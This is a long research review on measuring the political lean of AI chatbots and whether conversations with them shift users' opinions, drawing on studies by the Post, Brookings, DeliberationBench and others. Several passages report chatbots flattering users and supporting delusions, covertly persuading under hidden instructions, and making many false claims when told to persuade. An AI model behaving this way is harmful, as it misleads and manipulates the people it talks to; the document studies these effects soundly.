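Santurkar and colleagues left open whether a lean in multiple-choice answers would carry over to free text. Results for Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing social network Gab built on "conservative principles", suggest that it sometimes doesn't. When Brookings had chatbots take a Pew quiz with fixed answers, Arya's answers put it in the most right-wing category. In the Post's free-text test, half of Arya's replies contained only left-leaning arguments, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The Post ran its test some months later and used the programming interface rather than the consumer product that Brookings tested, so the answer format may not explain all of the difference.

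### What a thirty-word limit does

The Post took its questions from a 2025 academic study and gave each model a system prompt that limited answers to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. A reporter scored the replies by hand. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43 per cent and Grok 4.3 in 40 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 per cent of its answers. The Post also asked every question five times, and the proportions stayed fairly stable.

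OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Google could not reproduce Gemini's few one-sided replies. But *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, got similar results with the Post's prompt and then removed the prompt's features one at a time.

| Condition | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
| --- | --- | --- |
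| The Post's result | 80% | 43% |
| Replication without the word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Without any system prompt | 34% | 9% |
| Also without "fringe" questions | 16% | 0% |

The last row leaves out questions such as whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. The author kept a question only if at least 30 per cent of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30 per cent of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This seems reasonable, since opposing wars of conquest is weak evidence that a chatbot sides with Democrats. In the Post's test, Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for conquest, and the scoring counted this as balance.

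Few people ask for political answers in 30 words, so the lower figures are a better guide to what users read. When GPT-5.5 had room for only one side's argument, it nearly always left out the conservative side's. This shows what the model prioritizes when space is short, but not how one-sided ChatGPT is in ordinary use.

### Who scores the text

A simple rule gives nearly the same labels whether a person or a model applies it. The Post had both a reporter and a small OpenAI model sort replies, and the two agreed in 98 per cent of cases. In the replication, GPT-5.6 Sol matched the Post's labels in 178 of 180 cases.

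The scoring rule matters far more. In the replication, models rescored GPT-5.5's answers for any preference between the sides and found at least some preference for the left in 73 per cent, although only 16 per cent had contained left-leaning arguments alone. When the models judged each answer's overall leaning, they placed 67 per cent left of centre but only 10.5 per cent solidly left. Anyone who wants to show that ChatGPT is balanced, or that it is biased, can find a defensible rule that gives that result. A reader of the replication made the same point with a hypothetical model that always presents both sides but picks the left-wing policy whenever it is asked to choose. The Post's rule would score that model as perfectly balanced.

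Scorers agree less when they have to judge a whole answer. Aldahoul and colleagues took political questions that real people had typed into ChatGPT, put them to five newer models, and had three judge models classify each answer as liberal, conservative or neutral. Cohen's kappa between the judges averaged 0.38, where 1 is full agreement. Forum AI graded answers with a model it built with input from experts in foreign affairs and geopolitics, so its finding on Grok depends on what that model counts as bias. The finding also covers only which way the biased answers leaned, so it could be true even if Grok were rarely biased.

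Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked the public to judge the slant of chatbots' answers in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), the study from which the Post took its questions. They showed people anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics and asked them to compare the slant of two answers at a time (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). They collected 180,126 judgements from 10,007 Americans. On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven.

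OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted, about four times as much as Google's, which agrees with the Post's later test. The two tests placed some other companies differently. The raters saw DeepSeek's models as neutral on average, but the Post put DeepSeek second from the left. The raters also saw the models of xAI, which makes Grok, as the second most left-leaning. Brookings notes that a new version of Grok in July 2025 gave answers further to the right on more than half of a set of questions from the New York Times. The raters' test came before that, so a change in Grok probably explains at least part of the disagreement about it.

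Asking the public is appealing because a bias that nobody notices is hard to call a slant in the ordinary sense. But readers notice what an answer says more easily than what it leaves out, and they may mistake unwelcome facts for bias. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall reply, in the abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models*, that their topics are mostly questions of values that facts can't settle, and that people of both parties saw the slant. The point about values works well for the death penalty but less well for a topic such as school vouchers, where part of the argument is about how vouchers affect pupils.

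### From single answers to one number

The simplest way to combine the answers to a test with dozens of questions is to average them, counting every question equally. The usual alternative gives more weight to questions that separate liberals from conservatives.

Suppose a chatbot supports the Medicare expansion (−1) and gives the conservative answer (1) to two other questions. Its simple average is 0.33, to the right of centre. Weighting each question by the gap in support between Democrats and Republicans can move the chatbot to the left. If the gap is 60 percentage points for the Medicare expansion and 20 and 10 points for the other two questions, the weighted average is (−60 + 20 + 10) / 90, or −0.33, to the left of centre.

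Aldahoul and colleagues used principal components analysis, a standard technique that weights the answers to each question so that people's scores spread out as much as possible along a single line. For the 2022 CES questions, this line captured 32 per cent of the variation in people's answers. Strong Democrats averaged about −3 on it and strong Republicans about 4.2. All the models scored on the Democratic side, and some, including GPT-4o, were further left than the average strong Democrat. xAI's models were the most conservative on average, but still below zero.

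The choice of questions can matter as much as the weights. Brookings gave the same version of Grok two quizzes with fixed answer options. On the Political Compass, which has 62 statements, it scored clearly to the right of where another researcher's earlier test had placed Grok. On Pew's 16-question quiz, it came out as an "establishment liberal".

Grok's free-text answers also vary with the topic. In the test with real users' questions, Aldahoul and colleagues' judges classed 20 per cent of its answers as liberal, 13 per cent as conservative and the rest as neutral. Grok leaned right on war and the military, where the other models leaned left, and on surveillance and privacy. On criminal justice and economic systems, it was about as liberal as any of them. Grok could therefore appear to lean right in a test with many questions on foreign affairs and left in one about taxes and prisons. This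 is the most likely reason Forum AI and the Post disagree, since Forum AI's questions covered foreign affairs and the Post's included taxes, health care and the death penalty.

Some of Grok's conservative score is also doubtful, because it is strange to count a story in which Germany wins the Second World War as a view on policy. Judges labelled conservative 59 per cent of Grok's answers to 66 prompts for alternate histories about the Nazis. By a rough calculation, these make up a third of all its conservative answers.

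A chatbot that sides with the left on half the questions and with the right on the other half has an average of zero, the same as one that never takes a side. Aldahoul and colleagues tried to distinguish such cases by the variance of each model's answers on the CES items, and found that models were about as consistent as strong partisans. But they coded every answer as −1 or 1, with no value for a moderate answer, so the variance is always 1 minus the square of the average and adds no information to it. The models' typical variance of 0.60 means that about 82 per cent of their answers were on one side, and the median voter's 0.79 means about 73 per cent.

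A model can also score as moderate because it is guessing. The same researchers had models vote on 1,221 bills from Congress and rule on 1,749 Supreme Court cases, and the models looked far more moderate than they had on the CES. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models on the bills but among the most liberal on the CES. The researchers point out that the text of a bill or a case rarely shows which side is the liberal one. A model that can't tell will scatter its votes and end up near the middle, so its score is a poor guide to how it would answer a user's question about health care.

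### Refusals, wording and the route to the model

Chatbots often decline to take sides, so a researcher has to decide how to score refusals. If a chatbot answers 20 questions out of 100 and gives the liberal answer each time, it scores −1 if the researcher drops the refusals and −0.2 if the researcher counts them as zero. Neither method is clearly right. A user who gets a refusal hasn't heard a left-wing argument, but Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, point out that a chatbot that refuses only one side's requests is biased even if each refusal looks neutral.

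Refusals also depend on how insistently the researcher asks for an answer. Santurkar and colleagues found refusal rates as low as 1 or 2 per cent in their multiple-choice format. Brookings repeated its instruction to pick an option up to five times, and most chatbots complied after one or two reminders. Gemini never did, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than the previous version. When Claude did choose, it sometimes added that the choice was arbitrary, which is a reason not to record it as an opinion.

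Aldahoul and colleagues avoided most refusals by telling models to pretend to be a voter. They then checked whether the wording of the prompt affected the answers. Among 33 models that answered at least half of the questions under every wording, answers with and without the instruction to pretend agreed fairly well, with an average kappa of about 0.7. This is reassuring only for models that answer without the instruction. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave no usable answers without it, so its place on the scale reflects only how it answered when pretending to be a voter. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, changed its answers so much when the researchers shuffled the options that agreement on the 2022 CES questions was no better than chance.

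A chatbot's answers can also depend on whether researchers use the programming interface or the consumer app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which a simulated user raised conspiracy theories, delusions and pseudoscience. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and support for delusions, through the programming interface as in the app. ChatGPT-5 showed more in the app, but the difference was smaller. When the researchers retested one model through the same interface two months later, its behaviour had reversed.

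Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, found a smaller but systematic gap for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine standard tests, with accuracy averaging 3.4 percentage points higher through the programming interface than in the apps. Adding publicly circulated system prompts and changing the settings did not reliably remove the gap. Neither team measured political lean, so their results don't show whether the apps are further left or right. But a difference of a few points between two chatbots, measured through the programming interface, may not exist in the apps.

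### Where to put zero

Calling Grok "centre-right" requires a decision about where the centre is, even if the measurements are perfect. One natural choice is public opinion. If most people are to the right of a chatbot, it seems fair to say that the chatbot leans left, and anyone can check this against a survey. By this standard, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro lean left on the death penalty, since both argued against it in the Post's test and most Americans have supported it for decades.

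The public's position is often some way from the middle of the scale, though. If 60 per cent of people support the Medicare expansion, the public's average is −0.2, and a chatbot that gives both sides equal space is slightly to the right of the public. For a single yes-or-no question, the median is a worse measure because it equals the majority's answer, −1. Combining many questions helps, but the public can still be away from the middle. On a scale where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 the average strong Republican, Aldahoul and colleagues put the median voter near 0.30. A chatbot at 0.4 would be to the right of most voters but left of the midpoint between the parties.

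This could reconcile Burn-Murdoch's result with the Post's. He found that Grok moves most people to the right, and for that it only has to be to the right of them. If the public leans left on the questions he chose, Grok can be to the right of most people and still make more left-leaning arguments than right-leaning ones.

The political centre also differs between countries, so researchers have to place the models separately in each. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* describes a test from early 2026 in which Stephanie Brandl and colleagues had models respond to statements from Danish election quizzes. The team used the responses to place each model on one scale for economics and another for freedom and authority. All the models came out at or to the left of the Danish centre, close to the Social Democrats and a smaller party called The Alternative. When the team asked chatbots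 to recommend parties to fictitious voters, the recommendations didn't always match these positions. The chatbots recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and the free-market Liberal Alliance too often, and some never put the Conservatives first.

Giving equal space to both sides avoids the need for a survey. It also leaves the decision to the user, and people like it. Harrison reports that when Westwood, Grimmer and Hall told models to be neutral, readers trusted the answers more and thought them better. But someone has to decide what the two sides are, and how extreme or poorly supported a view can be and still get equal space. The Decoder objects that on some of the Post's topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights. A chatbot can also give both sides equal space but present the best argument for one and a weak argument for the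 other.

Chatbots have good reason to follow expert opinion on questions of fact. A chatbot that reports the evidence on vaccines or the costs of tariffs shouldn't have to move towards whichever party disputes it. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* adds that the partisan divide on tariffs has shifted. Many Republicans used to cite the evidence against them, so a chatbot could have moved left on this issue without changing its answer. Most policy questions also need a judgement of value, however. Economists can estimate how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate, but they aren't trained to judge how many job losses a pay rise would justify. Burn-Murdoch describes chatbots' positions as "expert-aligned", but that is a reason to favour them only on the factual part of a question.

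Another standard is what people would think after reading balanced material and discussing it with others who disagreed. This standard has some of the authority of public opinion but excludes the answers of people who have never considered the subject, and a chatbot that moved users toward those views would arguably be helping them. However, such views are expensive to measure, and the organisers' choice of material can affect the result. They have not been measured for most CES questions.

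It seems best to report a chatbot's position against at least two of these standards, and to treat a lean that appears under only one as doubtful. The left lean of GPT models passes this test, since they are to the left of the median CES respondent, gave mostly left-leaning arguments in the Post's short answers, and look slanted to readers from both parties. The claim that Grok is centre-right fails it. It is much safer to say that Grok is further right than ChatGPT, although the raters in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study saw both companies' models as left-leaning.

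### Whether the centre is neutral

Fisher and colleagues argue that no position is neutral, including the middle one. A moderate view on immigration, for example, is still a position, and people on both sides reject it. Saying nothing isn't neutral either, because inaction tends to favour whoever is already stronger. Hall makes the related point that balanced answers can strengthen the status quo. Outsiders also can't easily check whether a company has been neutral, since its intentions are hidden and the consequences of an answer are uncertain.

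The centre can also be factually wrong. If one party says that a vaccine causes autism and the other correctly says that it doesn't, a position halfway between them is false. Facts alone can't settle questions of value, but there is still no special reason to favour the middle on them, because it shifts whenever either party changes its position.

Even if these arguments are right, some answers can be more partisan than others. Someone who hears the best case for and against the Medicare expansion is freer to decide than someone who hears only one side, even if the writer had to judge what to include. Fisher and colleagues accept this. They adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality is a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to get closer to it.

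In a single reply, a chatbot can refuse to answer, offer a related fact instead, set out all reasonable views, or answer and label the answer as biased. All four options have drawbacks. Refusal frustrates users and may keep useful information from them. A fact can sound like an endorsement, for example when a user asks how much to spend on schools and the chatbot gives the current share of the budget. A list of views can be long and can make a weak view look respectable.

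Three other proposals apply to a chatbot as a whole. A company can make it answer everyone alike regardless of their politics, make it match each user's politics, or publish a description of its bias. The last proposal is to have a range of chatbots with different leanings, so that none dominates.

Under the Post's rule, a chatbot that sets out both sides scores zero, while one that gives a left-leaning answer scores as left-leaning even if it includes a clear warning. A chatbot that matches each user's politics could also average zero across the population, even though every committed liberal and conservative would hear only their own side.

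## What happens when people discuss policy with a default chatbot

A chatbot can lean left or right without changing anyone's mind, so only experiments with people can show whether chatbots moderate their users' opinions. Several teams have run such experiments with default chatbots, meaning ones not told to persuade or take a side. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) came closest to testing Burn-Murdoch's claims, because it measured both how widely opinions varied and how the chatbots differed.

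### Chatbots compared with deliberative polls

*DeliberationBench* takes its standard from deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing materials, bring them together to discuss the issues in small groups, let them question experts with opposing views, and then repeat the survey. The aim is to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had the time and information to consider it properly.

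Hewitt and colleagues propose judging a chatbot's influence by whether it moves opinions the way such a discussion does. People can accept this test even if they disagree about whether the correct answer to a question is on the left or the right.

The team took 65 proposals from four American polls that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran between 2019 and 2023. They recruited 4,088 Americans. Each participant rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, talked to one of six models, and rated the proposals again. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Scout. About a quarter of the participants, chosen at random, talked about travel instead. This control group also used a chatbot because many of the proposals were about chatbots, and simply trying one might change people's opinions on those proposals.

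In the policy conversations, the models' only standing instruction was not to reveal their name or company. Participants sent an average of 6.6 messages over about ten minutes. The opening message, which they could edit, said that the user was taking part in a survey and wanted a discussion partner to help explore their own views. This message probably made the chatbots more likely to ask questions and hold back their own positions than in some real conversations, where a user might type "should we have a wealth tax?" and expect an answer.

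On the US policy questions, participants' answers changed by an average of 0.94 points, and 44 per cent said the conversation had changed their views. On the questions about chatbots, the average change was 1.30 points. These averages measure the size of the change, not its direction, so if half the participants moved up a point and half moved down a point, the average change would be one point but average support for the proposal would be unchanged. The averages also include changes due to careless answering, since few people give exactly the same numbers twice. Opinions changed significantly more than in the control group, so the conversations had an effect, but they account for only part of the 0.94 points.

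To look for movement in a common direction, Hewitt and colleagues compared the change in average support for each proposal with the change in the deliberative poll. The two were positively correlated, so where deliberation had raised support for a proposal, talking to a chatbot tended to raise it too. Chance alone would produce a correlation this strong about 2 per cent of the time for the US policy questions (p = 0.02) and 1 per cent of the time for the questions about chatbots. People who had talked about travel did not show this pattern. The correlation also held within groups with different party loyalties or starting opinions.

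Default chatbots can therefore move people in a predictable direction on a given proposal. The correlation also fits Burn-Murdoch's description of chatbots' stances as "expert-aligned", because people in deliberative polls also hear from experts. It is much weaker evidence about whether chatbots move people left or right, since deliberation can move opinion either way. Hewitt and colleagues also point out that two processes can push opinion in the same direction for quite different reasons.

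### Whether opinions moved closer together

Under the 80/20 rule, the standard deviation (SD) of opinions falls by 20 per cent if a chatbot says the same thing to everyone. For a starting SD of 3 points, which is plausible on a scale from 0 to 10, that would be a fall of 0.6. The SD fell by 0.13 in the deliberative polls. After the conversations with chatbots, it rose by 0.11 on the US policy questions and by 0.10 on the questions about chatbots.

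The rise is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01), but the proper comparison is with the control group, and that difference fell just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.07). The experiment therefore doesn't establish that chatbots make people's opinions diverge. People may use more of the response scale the second time they answer. But the results are very hard to reconcile with as much convergence as the 80/20 rule assumes.

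The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican did not shrink either. It grew by 0.03 points (p = 0.71), while the deliberative polls had reduced it by 0.31. By a rough calculation, the standard error of the chatbot figure is about 0.08, so a true fall of much more than 0.15 is unlikely.

Neither measure isolates the hardliners whom Burn-Murdoch describes as moving inward. Suppose people discuss ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. Those at 0 and 10 move to 1 and 9, while many others, who had answered 5 because they had never thought about the issue, move to 2 or 8. The SD would rise even though the hardliners had softened. This explanation fits the unchanged party gap less well, because softer hardliners should have brought the parties closer together, unless the people who had just made up their minds split along party lines.

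Hewitt and colleagues offer chatbots' sycophancy as another explanation, since people in a deliberative poll meet others who disagree with them, but they did not test this. The best available experiment on whether talking to a chatbot moderates people's views found no such effect.

### Whether each chatbot pulled in its own direction

Burn-Murdoch also claimed that the direction depends on the chatbot. The six models in *DeliberationBench* include one from each of the developers he named, and they appeared to have similar effects on opinion. For each of the twelve topics, the researchers tested whether the models differed in how they changed opinions on its proposals. They found a difference on only one topic, targets for US emissions (p = 0.01), and it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Twelve tests have about an 11 per cent chance of producing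 at least one such result by luck.

Participants rated DeepSeek as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 significantly lower than the other models on most measures. But the ratings made no detectable difference to how much participants' opinions changed.

The result counts against large differences between chatbots, but the test was too weak to rule out modest ones. About 3,070 people discussed policy, which leaves about 43 for each combination of model and topic. If Grok's position were 0.2 and GPT's −0.2 on the scale from −1 to 1, their users would end up only 0.4 points apart on the 0 to 10 scale, even if they gave the chatbot's position a weight of 20 per cent. If individual changes have an SD of about 1.5 points, a comparison of two groups of 43 people would detect that difference on a single proposal only about a quarter of the time. Combining the topics would give a more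 sensitive test, but someone would first have to code every proposal as left or right.

The choice of proposals also limits the comparison with Burn-Murdoch. Of the 65 proposals, 36 are about chatbots, such as whether they should be allowed to offend people or act as romantic partners. The other 29 are about taxes, benefits, energy and voting. A few of these, such as requiring photo identification at the polls, would fit into the CES, but guns, abortion and policing are missing. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last deliberative poll on it. People have usually heard the arguments on such familiar issues and picked a side, so a conversation about them would probably change their views less than one about hydrogen fuel.

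Aldahoul and colleagues addressed part of this gap. Their experiment on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes found no shift in participants' opinions after ordinary conversations. For each topic, the researchers used their earlier measurements to choose the models with the most conservative and most liberal positions. Their choices for gun control included Grok 4.3 as a conservative model and GPT-4o as a liberal one. In the default condition, the model's only instructions were to stay on topic and behave naturally. After three minutes of conversation, participants said whether they supported or opposed a specific proposal.

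These conversations made people an estimated 0.2 percentage points less likely to take the side matching the model's measured position. If the true effect were at the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval and opinion were evenly split, users of the conservative-leaning and liberal-leaning models would have ended up about four points apart. Talking with another model, instructed to present both sides, also left opinions where they were in the control group.

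One reason may be that the models rarely expressed their lean in conversation. By the researchers' count, default conversations ended on the side of the model's measured position 50 per cent of the time, the rate expected by chance. A model that answers "support" when told to pretend to be a voter may well present both sides when a real person asks about the same proposal.

This null result has weaknesses too. Three minutes is short, and yes-or-no answers can't show whether someone became less sure of a view. In 391 conversations the participant never typed anything, though excluding those changed the results little. Most models lean left on the CES, so some of the "conservative" ones were probably just less liberal than the rest. The experiment therefore can't show what a strongly conservative default chatbot would do.

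The two experiments are compatible. A conversation with a default chatbot can change a person's rating by a point in either direction, and can shift average opinion on an unfamiliar proposal, without moving people towards the chatbot's own politics. Burn-Murdoch's formula assumes that everyone moves towards the chatbot's position, which neither experiment found.

### Asking for facts instead of opinions

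People also use chatbots to look things up, and even an accurate answer may influence them through its choice of facts or emphasis. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, with 1,912 Americans who read short accounts of two historical events. The events were the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and a series of student protests in 1968 that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments.

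Some participants read summaries from Wikipedia and others read summaries by GPT-4o. They then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average was 3.47 after Wikipedia and 3.57 after GPT-4o's default text, a difference of 0.14 SD. Text the researchers deliberately gave a liberal slant had about twice the effect.

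A score of 3 is a moderate opinion on this scale, so the default text moved the average slightly further from the middle. If default chatbots generally moderated opinions, the average should have moved closer to 3.

The finding is fragile, though. When Shu and colleagues looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default text had no significant effect on any of them. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis found moderate evidence that the text had no effect within these groups. The study also covers only two events, both left-wing protests, although GPT-4o's summaries of a wider range of similar events leaned the same way. Participants read a text and could not question it. The text was also not quite default, because the model was instructed to write as "a historian and teacher", but a simpler instruction produced the same slant.

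The comparison with Wikipedia is still useful because people who don't ask a chatbot will often look elsewhere. If a search engine would have moved their opinions just as far, switching to a chatbot makes no difference to public opinion, whatever the chatbot's lean.

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested how researching political topics with a chatbot affects people's beliefs in Britain. In the main trial, 1,147 people each researched two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Some used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model, and the others used a search engine. Everyone rated true and false claims on all four topics before and after, so the two topics each person had not researched served as a control.

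Doing research raised people's belief in true claims and lowered their belief in false ones. The estimated effect was 0.26 in the units of the researchers' statistical model, and using a chatbot instead of a search engine changed this by only 0.02. Chatbot users finished slightly faster. In a second trial, instructing GPT-4o to persuade or to flatter made no difference to how much people learned. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey also found that people in the United States who used ChatGPT to learn about crime rates or vaccine safety learned about as much as those who used Google.

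Luettgau and colleagues also asked about political opinions. After researching a topic, people agreed more with progressive statements about it and less with conservative ones. The estimated effect was 0.23, and using a chatbot again changed it by 0.02. Someone who had tested only chatbots would have attributed the leftward shift to them. Perhaps the evidence on these topics happened to favour the progressive statements, or perhaps web pages lean left and both tools reproduce that lean.

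Chatbots and search engines may still differ somewhat in their effect on opinions. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from −0.12 to 0.16, so the chatbots' effect could have been one and a half times the search engines' without the trial detecting it. The trial also offers little evidence on whether people's views became more moderate, because its measure of extremism counts people whose answers cross a point near the middle of the scale and misses anyone who moves from mildly to strongly progressive.

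In a separate survey after the 2024 British election, the same team asked people who had used chatbots for political information whether this had influenced them. About half said it had. Among those who reported an influence on their views, 63 per cent said it was in a liberal direction. People are poor judges of what changed their minds, and some respondents might have read the same things through a search engine.

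### Voters and chatbots in 2024

An earlier experiment did find that people moved in the direction of the chatbots' lean. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) recruited 935 registered American voters while Joe Biden was still running against Donald Trump. Of these, 695 discussed the candidates' policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo over five exchanges. The other 240 wrote down their thoughts on political questions without a chatbot. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone, but all three favoured Biden in what they wrote, even to Trump supporters.

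Participants divided 100 points between the candidates before and after the conversation. Biden's average share rose from 50.8 to 52.4. Compared with the control group, the increase was between 1.5 and 2.3 points, depending on the model.

The most dramatic-sounding result is the growth in Biden's lead from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Potter and colleagues calculated the lead by counting anyone who gave a candidate more than 50 points as one vote for that candidate, so a person who moved from 50 to 51 added a whole vote. About a quarter of the people who had been exactly neutral moved to Biden's side, so small changes in the middle produced much of the increase.

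Of the experiments with people, this one most resembles what Burn-Murdoch describes, at least on one side. Trump supporters raised Biden's share from 8.1 to 10.6 points on average, while Biden supporters stayed at 93.1. The gap between the two groups fell from 85 points to 82.5, a drop of about 3 per cent. Under the 80/20 rule, it would have fallen by 20 per cent if everyone had heard the same thing. Careless answering could explain part of even this small drop.

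The effect also didn't increase with the strength of the lean. GPT-4 favoured Biden least and had the largest estimated effect, while Llama 3 favoured him most and had the smallest, though the differences between the models could easily be chance. Participants' comments suggest why a strong lean might not make a chatbot more persuasive. Some Trump supporters who reduced their support praised the chatbot for making fair points about both candidates, while other Trump supporters found it biased and became more committed to him. If a chatbot persuades best when it seems fair, its measured position is a poor guide to how far it will move people, and multiplying that position by a fixed weight will give the wrong effect.

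The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Its models are several generations old, and the choice between two famous politicians isn't a policy question. Potter and colleagues also could not tell whether the models' lean or something else about the conversations had influenced people. The experiment remains the best evidence that a default chatbot can steer people towards one side without being instructed to, but later tests on policy, with newer models, have not found the same effect.

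### The missing long trial

All of these experiments measured opinions after a single session. Daniel Karell, the senior author of the study on historical summaries, says in AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias* that the effects are modest but "could compound" if people often use chatbots for factual information. Aldahoul and colleagues raise the same possibility, but expect the effect of any one conversation to fade within days or weeks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a summary of the British trials, lists long-term effects as a subject for future research.

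Measuring how a default chatbot affects people's policy opinions would require a trial that randomly assigns some people to use one for weeks and others to go without. No such trial appears to have been published. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) comes close, since part of its sample used an unmodified chatbot for eight weeks. But these people were the comparison group for a chatbot with hidden instructions to persuade, and nobody in the experiment went without a chatbot. Comparing the groups therefore can't reveal a change that all the chatbots caused equally.

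Trials of this length are feasible. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned X users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted users' political opinions in a conservative direction. Earlier research on Meta's platforms had found no political effect from turning the algorithm off, so a result for one product may not apply to another. Likewise, a result for Grok may not apply to ChatGPT.

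*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a six-month trial of ordinary chatbot use with 600 to 900 adults, which would also test a chatbot instructed to offer balanced perspectives. The sample may be too small. With 300 to 450 people in each of two groups, a simple comparison reliably detects only differences of about 0.2 SD or more, and the difference between GPT-4o's text and Wikipedia's was 0.14 SD. Adjusting for participants' initial opinions would help, because most people's political views change little in six months. But if the true effect is as small as the single-conversation experiments suggest, the trial would need several thousand people.

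## How far chatbots told to persuade move people, and how often politics comes up

Without a long trial, experiments with chatbots told to persuade can still give a rough upper limit on how far a single conversation moves people, because the chatbot argues for one position throughout. According to Rosen-Birch, Burn-Murdoch took the 20 per cent in his formula from one of these experiments. Such conversations affect public opinion only if people talk to chatbots about politics, and surveys and conversation logs give some idea of how often they do.

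### What the study in *Science* measured

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models. The researchers told the model which of 707 political positions to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

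A chatbot told to persuade moved people an average of 9.4 points towards the position it argued for, relative to a control group, and moved those who had initially disagreed by 15.2 points. People who only read a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved 6.1 points, about 70 per cent as far as those who talked to it. A month after the conversations with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained.

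The models persuaded best when they gave people a lot of facts. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points. Adapting the argument to the person's views and background added only about 0.4 points.

When chatbots made more claims, they also made more false ones. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. False claims didn't seem to persuade better than true ones, so the errors look like a by-product of making so many claims.

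Default chatbots also give long answers full of facts. If most of those facts happened to favour one side, a chatbot might persuade people without openly arguing for anything, but this study didn't test that.

### Whether a 20 per cent pull follows from it

Turning this shift in points into the weight that Burn-Murdoch's formula needs takes two assumptions, about the chatbot's position and about where people started.

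If the chatbot's position is 100, because it argued for full agreement, and the average participant started at 50, a shift of 9.4 points is 19 per cent of the distance between them. If the people who disagreed started at 25 on average, their shift of 15.2 points is 20 per cent of the remaining 75. These starting points are guesses, but reasonable ones, since the researchers chose some of the issues because public support for them was moderate. The number is therefore less arbitrary than Rosen-Birch made it sound in UnHerd. It is a fair estimate of how far people move immediately after a chatbot spends nine minutes arguing for one end of the scale.

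Burn-Murdoch applied the study to a different case, chatbots with positions near the centre and no instruction to persuade anybody. The study doesn't show how far a person at 90 moves after hearing a mildly left-leaning answer.

The experiment also can't support half of his claim about moderation. Under the 80/20 rule, a left-wing hardliner who talks to a centre-left chatbot moves to the right. But the chatbot in the experiment always argued for the end of the scale, so nobody held a more extreme view than the one it argued for. The experiment therefore didn't test whether people become more moderate after hearing a milder version of their own opinion. They may well just feel confirmed in it.

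The effect also fades. If 36 to 42 per cent of it remains after a month, a weight of 20 per cent falls to 7 or 8 per cent.

### Why one weight doesn't fit every topic or chatbot

People's opinions of famous politicians move much less than their opinions on policy. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues in which chatbots argued for a candidate in three national elections. Two months before the 2024 US election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about ten points.

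If the average Trump voter put Harris at 10 out of 100, 3.9 points is about 4 per cent of the distance to full support. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary, reports that the effect reached double digits on a ballot measure in Massachusetts. Many CES items concern subjects on which Americans made up their minds long ago, such as guns and abortion, so the right weight for them may be nearer to 4 per cent than to 20, even for a chatbot told to persuade.

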